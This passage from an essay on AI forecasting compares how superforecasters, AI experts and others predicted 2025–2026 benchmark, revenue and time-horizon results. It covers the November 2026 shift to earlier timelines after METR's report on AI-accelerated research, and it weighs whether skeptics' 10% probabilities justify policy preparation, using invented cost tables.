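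The slow scenario has the same problem at the other end. Bouchard objected that it assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and she put its chance of coming true by 2030 at well under 0.1%. A respondent who agreed with her would still have had to choose it as the closest option. She also worried that calling such a future "slow" makes a faster one seem like the sensible middle. One of LEAP's researchers replied that "best matching" covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Those respondents were close to right about software, judging by METR's later results, but not about household robots.

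LEAP's answers about AGI suggest that the wording of the question matters a lot. The 20% chance by 2039 implies only about 3 to 7% by the end of 2030, under the same two assumptions about the yearly chance as before. The AI experts in the economists' study gave the rapid scenario 16% by then, even though it also requires robots. Neither the difference in people nor the year or two that LEAP's panel might take to agree that AGI had arrived seems enough to explain the gap. LEAP's own experts gave the rapid scenario in 2030 a median of 20%, and two months later their answers about AGI implied a 20% chance by 2039. The simplest explanation is that many of them would call a future "rapid" well before they would say it had AGI.

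It is also unclear from the economists' other forecasts how literally they took the scenario. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.3% a year until 2030 and 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% in both periods without that assumption. Under rapid progress, the share of adults working or looking for work is forecast to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing only about half of the drop. By then, machines in the scenario would have been better than people at most tasks, at the same cost or less, for 20 years.

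That could be a reasonable forecast. The economists pointed out that factories took decades to benefit from electricity, power plants and data centers take years to build, and no rich country has sustained double-digit growth. The scenario describes what AI can do, and the instructions warned that laws and habits might delay its use. But we would also expect this forecast from people who read about AI that surpasses humans and pictured something less capable, such as a very good office assistant. LEAP's panel seems to have pictured something more drastic. In the ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid.

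Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth may therefore give human-level AI about the same odds as one who forecasts 5%.

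## 2025 and 2026: how the cautious forecasts scored, and who revised them

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI by 2039 or 2050, but many of the people who made such forecasts also predicted how AI would do on particular tests within a few years, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Most of these forecasters underestimated progress. In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI much earlier, though hardly any of them had been skeptics.

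### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, and four of those were about tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned in 2022 to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
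| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four scores. If that counts as one surprise, it favors the experts by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results, as if they were independent, would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

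The superforecasters matched the experts over all 38 questions partly because they did better on climate technology. Expecting slow progress worked fairly well there, although it worked badly for AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also expected far too much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air, and the experts were further off.

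Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly on questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that never happened, which weakens this result as support for extrapolating AI progress.

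The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including the one on which the superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panelists had seen three more years of progress, and they still guessed low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

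One reader pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems, so a forecast of 14% meant about two. Before GPT-5.2, four models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. This is real progress, but less than the difference between the 14% forecast and the 33% result suggests.

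In spring 2026 the panelists forecast a time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% reliability, the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had shown up in less than three weeks. (METR's figure of 27 hours, which comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is for 50% reliability and can't be used to score these forecasts.)

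The superforecasters were less cautious than the experts on this question. They gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts gave the same chance by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a disagreement over how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, whose scale of technological impact LEAP uses, predicted 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems have since probably matched superforecasters at predicting real events, so Cowen's forecast was much closer, at least on the institute's own test.

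### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and had joined LEAP's panel that August. By his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd himself underestimated it by less than most. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly.

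| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
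| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

(The 53% is higher than the institute's 33% for GPT-5.2, perhaps because the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro change over time.)

Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also expected low scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when steady progress tends to multiply them. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

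The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which AI Impacts appears to have posted in September 2026. The researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

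Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to include and did not apply a scoring rule to all the groups. He has long argued that AGI might come soon. But he reports his own failures at length, and his ranking of experts above superforecasters agrees with the XPT results. He also says most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Todd assumes that whatever company leaders promise in 6 months will take 6 to 18 months. Applied to AGI, this rule would turn their forecasts of 1 to 4 years into 1 to 12 years. The rule may not work for AGI, because Todd derived it from claims about the next year or two, which people can correct as they go.

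*AI 2027*, the enthusiasts' best-known scenario, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised that to about 75%. But even they underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company's annualized revenue would be $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

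### Later dates, equally good forecasts

A survey of forecasts for 2025 did not find that people who expect AGI later are worse at predicting AI, although Todd's ranking suggests they are. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Their median forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a test of machine learning research. The medians were seven percentage points too high for a programming test, 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test, and about 13 points too low for a test of everyday computer use.

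People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their forecasts were lower on average, so they would have scored worse if those forecasts had been much too low.

However, very few of these people were skeptics. Half of the sample expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group had dates in the 2030s. Someone who expects machines to do every task by 2036 is closer to Todd than to the median superforecaster in the XPT. The survey is therefore evidence that people who follow AI closely can expect HLMI around 2035 without making poor short-range forecasts, but it provides very little evidence about people who expect it in 2070.

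Early in 2026, forecasts began to look too slow again. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at 50% reliability by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had measured about 12 hours, compared with about five for the best model when she made the forecast. The measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, but she thought her forecast already looked much too conservative.

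### The revisions of November 2026

On November 5, METR published a report based on three months inside Anthropic. Its researchers estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though no figure from 1.3 to 3 times would have surprised them. They guessed that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI itself.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

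They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

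They checked the METR estimate against several trends. Extending either the recent rate of progress or Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Using AI researchers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so the dates could be too late, but people may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

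The 4% is a reason to forecast earlier dates, because progress was faster than the group expected. It is also a reason to trust the group's next forecast less, because its model did badly and the group couldn't firmly explain why. Most of the new evidence comes from one company, and METR had to redact much of the report.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The revision appears in *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article about experts who changed their forecasts because AI is speeding up research. Neither Sentinel nor the AI Futures Project was skeptical before November. Sentinel's 2031 date was already earlier than that of nearly everyone in the surveys.

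Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects powerful AI soon, thinks some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks many of the revisions were months overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said their research was speeding up.

### Who changed their mind, and who did not

Dwarkesh Patel made the clearest reversal among people who had doubted short timelines. For about 18 months, the podcaster had argued that AI's inability to learn on the job kept it from being very useful. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

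In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls the idea that today's models can replace office workers "totally wrong". He argues that AI doesn't have to do every job if it can do AI research, because the research would supply whatever is missing. AI has solved hard mathematical problems without being able to ask deep questions or invent new fields. He thinks those abilities matter much less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter. An AI that tirelessly tries combinations of known ideas could find many such improvements.

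Ege Erdil, whom Ord used as his example of long timelines and who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, moved much less. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a self-sustaining burst of software progress in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's estimate implies up to a 20% chance of extreme superintelligence by about 2029. He doubts that better AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. His median date for full automation is now 2040; his earlier median was 2045 for remote work alone.

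Others have not revised their forecasts. At a conference in December, Marcus still ruled out AGI in 2027. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). He was responding to METR's November tests, in which models designed new ways of evaluating AI and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This result is also a problem for Patel's argument, since designing evaluations is part of AI research.

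The writer Ramez Naam (2026) went further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the forecasters were relying on the wrong data. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own research. His comparisons imply that, at 80% reliability, AI could handle real tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He contrasts this with a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he reconstructed from a general index of AI ability rather than measured. METR's measured horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is a safer comparison and is still about 15 times OpenAI's figure, though for a different model. Naam also answers some objections, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

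### What a missed benchmark is worth

Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 was undecided between two views of AI. On the slow view, human-level AI had a 2% chance of arriving by 2036, and on the fast view it had a 20% chance. If the superforecaster gave the slow view 80% and the fast view 20%, the overall chance was

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Now suppose that the XPT's AI results had a 10% chance under the slow view and a 25% chance under the fast view, roughly the average probabilities that superforecasters and experts, respectively, assigned to them. If we treat the results as a single piece of evidence, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the fast view to 38% and the overall chance of human-level AI by 2036 to 8.9%, a substantial increase that still leaves the forecaster skeptical.

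The same surprise is a bigger problem for someone who gives human-level AI a 1 in 10,000 chance. An estimate that low requires near certainty about how AI will develop over the next decade, and many careful people couldn't predict its development over two or three years. Anyone who gives such a low estimate should raise it unless they have a separate reason for their confidence.

Many skeptics do have a separate reason, which is that they never thought benchmark scores measured progress toward human-level AI. The calculation above doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that anyone who expected higher scores also expected human-level AI sooner.

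Revenue is harder for the skeptics to explain than test scores. The forecasters in Epoch's review expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Spending on that scale suggests that companies find AI useful in practice. But a tool that helps employees a great deal may still be unable to do a whole job.

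### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure the difference by giving models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. People grade the results by the standards they apply to human work. Benchmarks contain mostly tasks that are easy to grade, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two other reasons they can be misleading. Many compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and companies sometimes train their models for the test.

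In the October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. So benchmarks did not reflect the large difference between two leading models, or how far both fell short of a competent employee.

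The models had much the same weaknesses that skeptics describe. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would struggle to correct themselves without supervision. An AI researcher needs the skills the models were weak in, and Patel's argument depends on AI either acquiring those skills soon or managing without them.

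One small organization's tasks can't represent all human work, and Epoch's standard may be higher than most employers'. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. The best average also rose by 17 percentage points between October and November, if the two rounds were graded alike. At that rate, a model would meet the standard within months. But the last part may be the hardest, as the skeptics in the 2023 debate argued using the example of self-driving cars. If a model does 82% of what an employee should do, an employee still has to find and fix the rest.

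## 2025 and 2026: the argument that skeptics have conceded the point

Someone who wants governments to prepare for human-level AI can try to persuade skeptics that it is near. Since 2025, several writers have tried something easier, which is to argue that the dates skeptics already give are early enough. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Even skeptics give human-level AI a real chance of arriving within ten to twenty years.
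2. A real chance of so large a change is a reason to prepare now.
3. The case for preparing therefore doesn't depend on who is right about the median date.

The argument appeals partly because median dates keep moving. According to Wiblin (2026), forecasts became much earlier at the start of 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but by the end of the year they were even later than before the release. By August 2026, 80,000 Hours was describing another swing toward early dates. A government that planned around the median would have changed its plans three times in about a year and a half.

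### Toner, Ord and Colbourn

Toner (2025) argues in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that "the prospect of reaching human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring". Before ChatGPT, she writes, people with "short timelines" said that very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start work at once on safety research, security at AI companies and international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, because all of this could take years or decades. People with "long timelines" replied that nothing suggested such AI would arrive in the next 30 years, so it made more sense to work on present problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks this was a sensible debate, but many of today's skeptics give dates that would once have counted as short timelines, so they can no longer make the long-timelines argument.

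Toner doesn't say that human-level AI is near, and in *Helen Toner*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, she said she didn't really identify as having short timelines, now that the phrase means expecting superintelligence by about 2030. She thinks advanced AI is likely enough to deserve a lot of preparation, which she distinguishes from thinking it very likely. Rob Wiblin made a similar argument in early 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, which ends with a section called "Even long timelines are short".

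Toner's argument relies on dates, so skeptics have to accept more than its conclusion requires. Someone who expects human-level AI in 15 years presumably gives it about an even chance of arriving by then. Most of the cautious forecasters in the surveys give it a lower chance, but 10% might be enough to justify preparing.

Toby Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought starts from disagreement among experts and doesn't depend on skeptics conceding anything. Ord argues that being confident in a narrow range of dates requires believing that equally well-informed people rarely see things more clearly than you do, when in fact they do about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody can judge all of their evidence. He concludes that most people should spread their probability widely, as he does with a median of 2038 and a one-in-five chance within five years.

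He uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast to illustrate the danger of planning for one date. The forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A planner who considered only the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

In July, Ord's median was still 2038. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he also gave reasons to expect a longer wait. Nobody knows how many more benchmarks AI has to master after the current ones, for example, and recent progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answers. He thinks that governments pay too little attention to early dates and that some of his colleagues are too confident in them.

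In January 2026, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause on AGI, proposed in *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) that the headline date should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. He would also make that year the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligent AI. He took his own 10% year from a forecast whose 80% confidence interval began in 2027. That leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date, so his headline year was 2026, though he allowed that other forecasts might put it in 2027. He wrote that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more than it is doing about AI.

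Colbourn used a forecast from people who expect AGI fairly soon, but his rule can also be applied to cautious forecasters. LEAP's experts have a headline date of 2050, and their answers imply a 20% chance by 2039. The probability reaches 10% in late 2032 if the yearly chance is constant from May 2026, or in 2035 if the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily. Colbourn's rule would therefore make the experts' headline date at least 15 years earlier without any change in their opinions.

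The drawback is that a year with a 10% chance of AGI will usually pass without it. Ord worries that when a named year passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss everyone who mentioned it, and he expects *AI 2027* to be dismissed this way. Colbourn's proposal would make the problem worse. If each year carried a 10% chance, the headline every January would be "this year", and there would be a 73% chance that the first three years passed without AGI.

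One reader of the Forethought essay suggested instead publishing the 25%, 50% and 75% dates together, as American colleges do with admitted students' test scores. Another thought three numbers would confuse most of his friends. Ord himself suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording includes the chance of an early arrival without making a single year sound like a prediction.

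### Which skeptics, and how large a change

Toner's evidence may come from too narrow a group. A reader discussing Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum said that when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes". The reader suggested that timelines had shortened only among the people Toner knew about in technology circles. Skeptics who think the subject is silly rarely publish a date, so a collection of skeptics' dates will leave most of them out.

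The physicists were asked about their own jobs, which may be among the harder ones to automate. The reader also admitted that they might not know what the latest AI could do, although technology enthusiasts might equally not understand modern physics. Surveys provide better evidence than either group, because they reach people who would never write an essay about AGI. In 2023, the median AI researcher who gave probabilities saw a 10% chance of machines doing every task within ten years. Surveys miss people who refuse to answer, and a few skeptics, such as Bouchard, have publicly given AGI far less than a 1% chance by the early 2030s. A large number of skeptics, but not all, have therefore conceded a real chance of near-term AGI.

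Another reader, commenting under the essay on Toner's own site, thought the burden of proof still lay with people who expect AGI soon. The reader cited the AAAI panel's finding that 76% of researchers doubted current approaches would lead to AGI, and a report that expert forecasters stayed skeptical even after hearing the arguments. Both are reasons to doubt an early median forecast, but Toner's argument needs only a 10% chance by 2036, which neither rules out.

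A more serious problem is that the skeptics' figures are for different events. The economists' 14% is the chance that a rapid-progress scenario will describe 2030 better than two slower ones, while Richard Sutton's 25% is for understanding intelligence. The Metaculus forecasts Colbourn relied on raise a similar problem. A commenter pointed out that Metaculus counts "weak AGI" as achieved when one system passes a Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learns an old video game. A company could train a model on those tasks that might be good at nothing else.

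Colbourn answered that the system had to be unified and would surely be able to do much more. He also added a missing step to his post, that AGI would automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence. The commenter replied that the test didn't require the ability to do AI research, and that a forecaster who cares about automated research should forecast it directly. Colbourn accepted that a company could train a model for the test, but said that nobody seemed to be doing so. That makes the forecast more informative than the commenter feared, but a 10% chance of passing four tests still doesn't imply a 10% chance of superintelligence.

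Ord's event is vague in a different way. He wants to forecast when AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and when it would be doubling the pace of science. A critic of the Forethought essay said people would argue for years over whether AI had reached that point. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. A forecast of when AI can do 99% of remote jobs is easier to check, but it depends heavily on how hard the last few jobs are. A planner would also still need to work out how that date relates to the one by which AI has to be safe. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see from below and bring ropes for, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they have entered it.

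Even with a precise definition, skeptics may accept that human-level AI could come soon but deny that it would change much. The skeptics in the 2023 debate, for example, expected "powerful AI" this century but saw very little chance of explosive economic growth before 2070. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 10% chance of transforming society soon afterward if it does, is conceding a 1% chance of the change that Ord and Colbourn want to prepare for.

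A change can be worth preparing for without being explosive. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected even rapid progress in AI to raise growth only modestly, but they expected it to reduce the share of adults working or looking for work. Their forecast is a good reason to think about taxes and benefits, but not much of a reason to ban superintelligence.

### What a 10% answer tells us

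Ten percent is a round number that someone who has never thought about the question might well give to avoid sounding closed-minded, and few of the researchers in the 2023 survey had thought about it extensively. Even people who have thought about it a great deal may not trust their figures much. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was uncomfortable giving AGI a 3% to 10% chance within 10 to 15 years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he explains that a single probability mixes things he has thought through with things he hasn't, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in 15 years. He also thinks that publishing such numbers encourages people to copy one another. Ten skeptics who say 10% because they all read the same survey provide little more evidence than one.

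Ord replies that "we don't know" is the best short summary of the evidence, and that not knowing creates obligations. In his example, the mayor of a town by a volcano can't pick the most convenient date when experts disagree about when it will erupt.

Ignorance is a poor reason to act as if the probability were zero, but it gives no more reason to choose 10% than 3% or 25%. Davidson's method for someone who knows little about AI gave probabilities from 1% to 18% by 2036, depending on the assumptions. A planner who suspects that a skeptic's 10% is a guess should check whether they would make the same decision at both ends of such a range.

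A group's average also doesn't show what its skeptics concede, because a confident minority can pull it up, as one did in the 2023 survey. We need the skeptics' individual answers to find that out.

This is a problem for Toner's argument, but much less so for Ord's. Suppose you think there is a one-in-four chance that the enthusiasts understand AI better, and they give human-level AI a 40% chance within ten years. Otherwise the skeptics are right, and they give it 1%. Your own probability should be

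0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 1% ≈ 10.8%

A probability of 10.8% is the right estimate for someone who can't tell which group to trust, even though nobody in either group believes it. The skeptics have conceded only 1%.

The weak point in Ord's argument is giving the enthusiasts one chance in four, which treats the experts as roughly equal. People with strong views often don't see them that way. One commenter on his essay gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and said that considering other experts' opinions made little difference. Bouchard would presumably give the enthusiasts far less than one chance in four. If she gave them one in a thousand and otherwise kept to her own 1 in 10,000, her estimate would rise only to about 1 in 2,000.

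### Whether a real chance is enough

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Toner, used to defend AI safety work by pointing out that a few people scan the sky for asteroids and that everyone seems glad they do. The philosophical essay *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* requires skeptics to accept only a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, which is even less than Toner's argument requires. The essay argues that this is enough because the stakes are extremely high and nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long afterward.

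A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* replied that even a real chance of superintelligence wouldn't make it a good problem to work on. Effective altruists usually judge a problem by its importance, whether more work would help, and whether others are neglecting it, and the commenter thought this one failed the last two tests. A reply to the skeptics there instead defends the probability, on the grounds that superintelligence should be more likely than usual in a decade when AI has just made extraordinary progress and a fair number of experts think it could come soon. That is a sensible reason to go above 1%, but it gives no guidance to people who don't know what to do about superintelligence.

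Ord's volcano example gives a better answer. If the eruption might come within a year, the town has no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, but it can draw up an evacuation plan. If it might take ten years, the town should start on the earthworks as well. The evacuation plan costs little and is useful on almost any forecast, while the earthworks are worth building only if their benefits justify the expense. Toner's list of preparations includes better ways to measure and understand AI systems, independent checks on AI companies, and more technical expertise in government, and most of these are more like the evacuation plan.

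Several writers doubt there is time to wait for clearer evidence, as skeptics might prefer. In Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, Karnofsky agreed that the group of people discussing such forecasts was too small, too similar and too inward-looking, but he didn't think there was time to wait for a mature field of experts to form. Ord also doubts that the uncertainty will go away before the event happens. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the view it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years of the essay, in which case a distant risk could become immediate faster than most governments pass laws.

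One argument for waiting is that early preparations can be wrong. Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no large language models, and that by 2035 AI may use different technology and come from different companies. Rules written around today's chatbots could be useless by then. This is a good reason to delay detailed rules, but not to delay work that is slow to start and stays useful when the technology changes, such as training experts.

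People who agree on the probabilities can also disagree about where to put their effort. The commenter who gave even odds to automated AI research within five years thinks most people should concentrate on early dates, because the world is less prepared for them and a world like the present one is easier to plan for. Ord replies that a book that takes five years to have an effect, for example, still keeps about 80% of its expected value if transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving first. He wants different people to specialize in different dates.

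### An example with invented costs

Suppose a government is considering three independent measures against the disruption that human-level AI would cause if it arrived within 15 years. The costs and savings below are invented and are in billions of dollars. The last three columns show the expected saving minus the cost.

| Measure | Cost | Saving if human-level AI arrives | At 1% | At 7% | At 20% |
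| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An emergency plan and a small team to test AI | 0.1 | 20 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +3.9 |
| A larger system of retraining and benefits | 2 | 40 | −1.6 | +0.8 | +6 |
| Strict limits on AI development | 15 | 100 | −14 | −8 | +5 |

A measure is worth its cost if the probability is higher than the cost divided by the saving. That threshold is 0.5% for the emergency plan, 5% for retraining and 15% for the limits. Someone at 1% and someone at 20% should therefore both want the plan, despite disagreeing about dates, but only the second should want retraining and the limits. The forecaster at 7% should want the plan and retraining but not the limits.

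The median therefore matters for the expensive measure but not for the cheap one. Even for the expensive one, the relevant number is the probability within 15 years, which two people with the same median can disagree about.

The plan is also not worth its cost if the probability is low enough. At 1 in 10,000, it costs $100 million and has an expected saving of only $2 million. A skeptic who believes that figure can consistently refuse to pay for the plan, which is one reason it matters whether such estimates are justified.

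The results depend just as much on the stakes. If human-level AI would do only a tenth as much damage, and each measure would save a tenth as much, the emergency plan needs a probability above 5% and retraining one above 50%. The limits would not be worth their cost even if human-level AI were certain to arrive. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction would set the thresholds much lower. Ord notes that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. Two people who both give a probability of 7% could therefore disagree about every measure in the table.

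Some preparations are useful whether or not human-level AI arrives. One of Toner's readers argued that AI was already affecting programmers, illustrators and customer service workers, so society needed to prepare even if AGI was 20 years away. If the retraining system would bring $1.8 billion of benefits in any case, only $0.2 billion of its cost has to be justified by the chance of human-level AI, and its probability threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%.

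If the government thinks 1% and 20% are equally plausible and has to choose now, it should use the average, 10.5%. It would then pay for the plan and the retraining but not the limits. If it expects to learn more soon, it could also put off the retraining, at the risk that human-level AI arrives in the meantime.

In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter if a proposal is strong enough, and that a proposal that depends on every small change is probably too fragile to work on. She believes an indefinite pause on developing frontier models is strong enough, though she accepts that not every policy is. But a pause is more like the limits in the table than the emergency plan, because it would delay whatever good the models could do. Whether that delay is justified depends on how likely dangerous AI is to arrive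 without a pause, so supporters of a pause need the skeptics to concede more than a small chance of that.

### What someone who says 10% has accepted

A skeptic who gives human-level AI a 10% chance within 15 years has accepted that it is possible and can't dismiss it as science fiction. The skeptic has also accepted that the chance isn't negligible, since people routinely insure themselves against much less likely events. "It probably won't happen" is therefore not enough to justify ignoring it. There could be other good reasons to ignore it, for example that nothing useful can be done yet, that the change would be mild, or that the money would do more good elsewhere, but the skeptic has to argue for them.

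The skeptic's forecast gives a 90% chance that human-level AI won't arrive in that time, so the skeptic hasn't accepted that it is likely. The forecast also implies nothing about language models, because most of the remaining 10% could come from a method that hardly anyone uses today, as the critics who are building alternatives show.

Danger is also a separate question. Toner says she began working on AI because large new technologies change society for better and worse, not because she thought AI would definitely kill everyone. Yann LeCun has said human-level AI might be about a decade away, but he is not worried about extinction.

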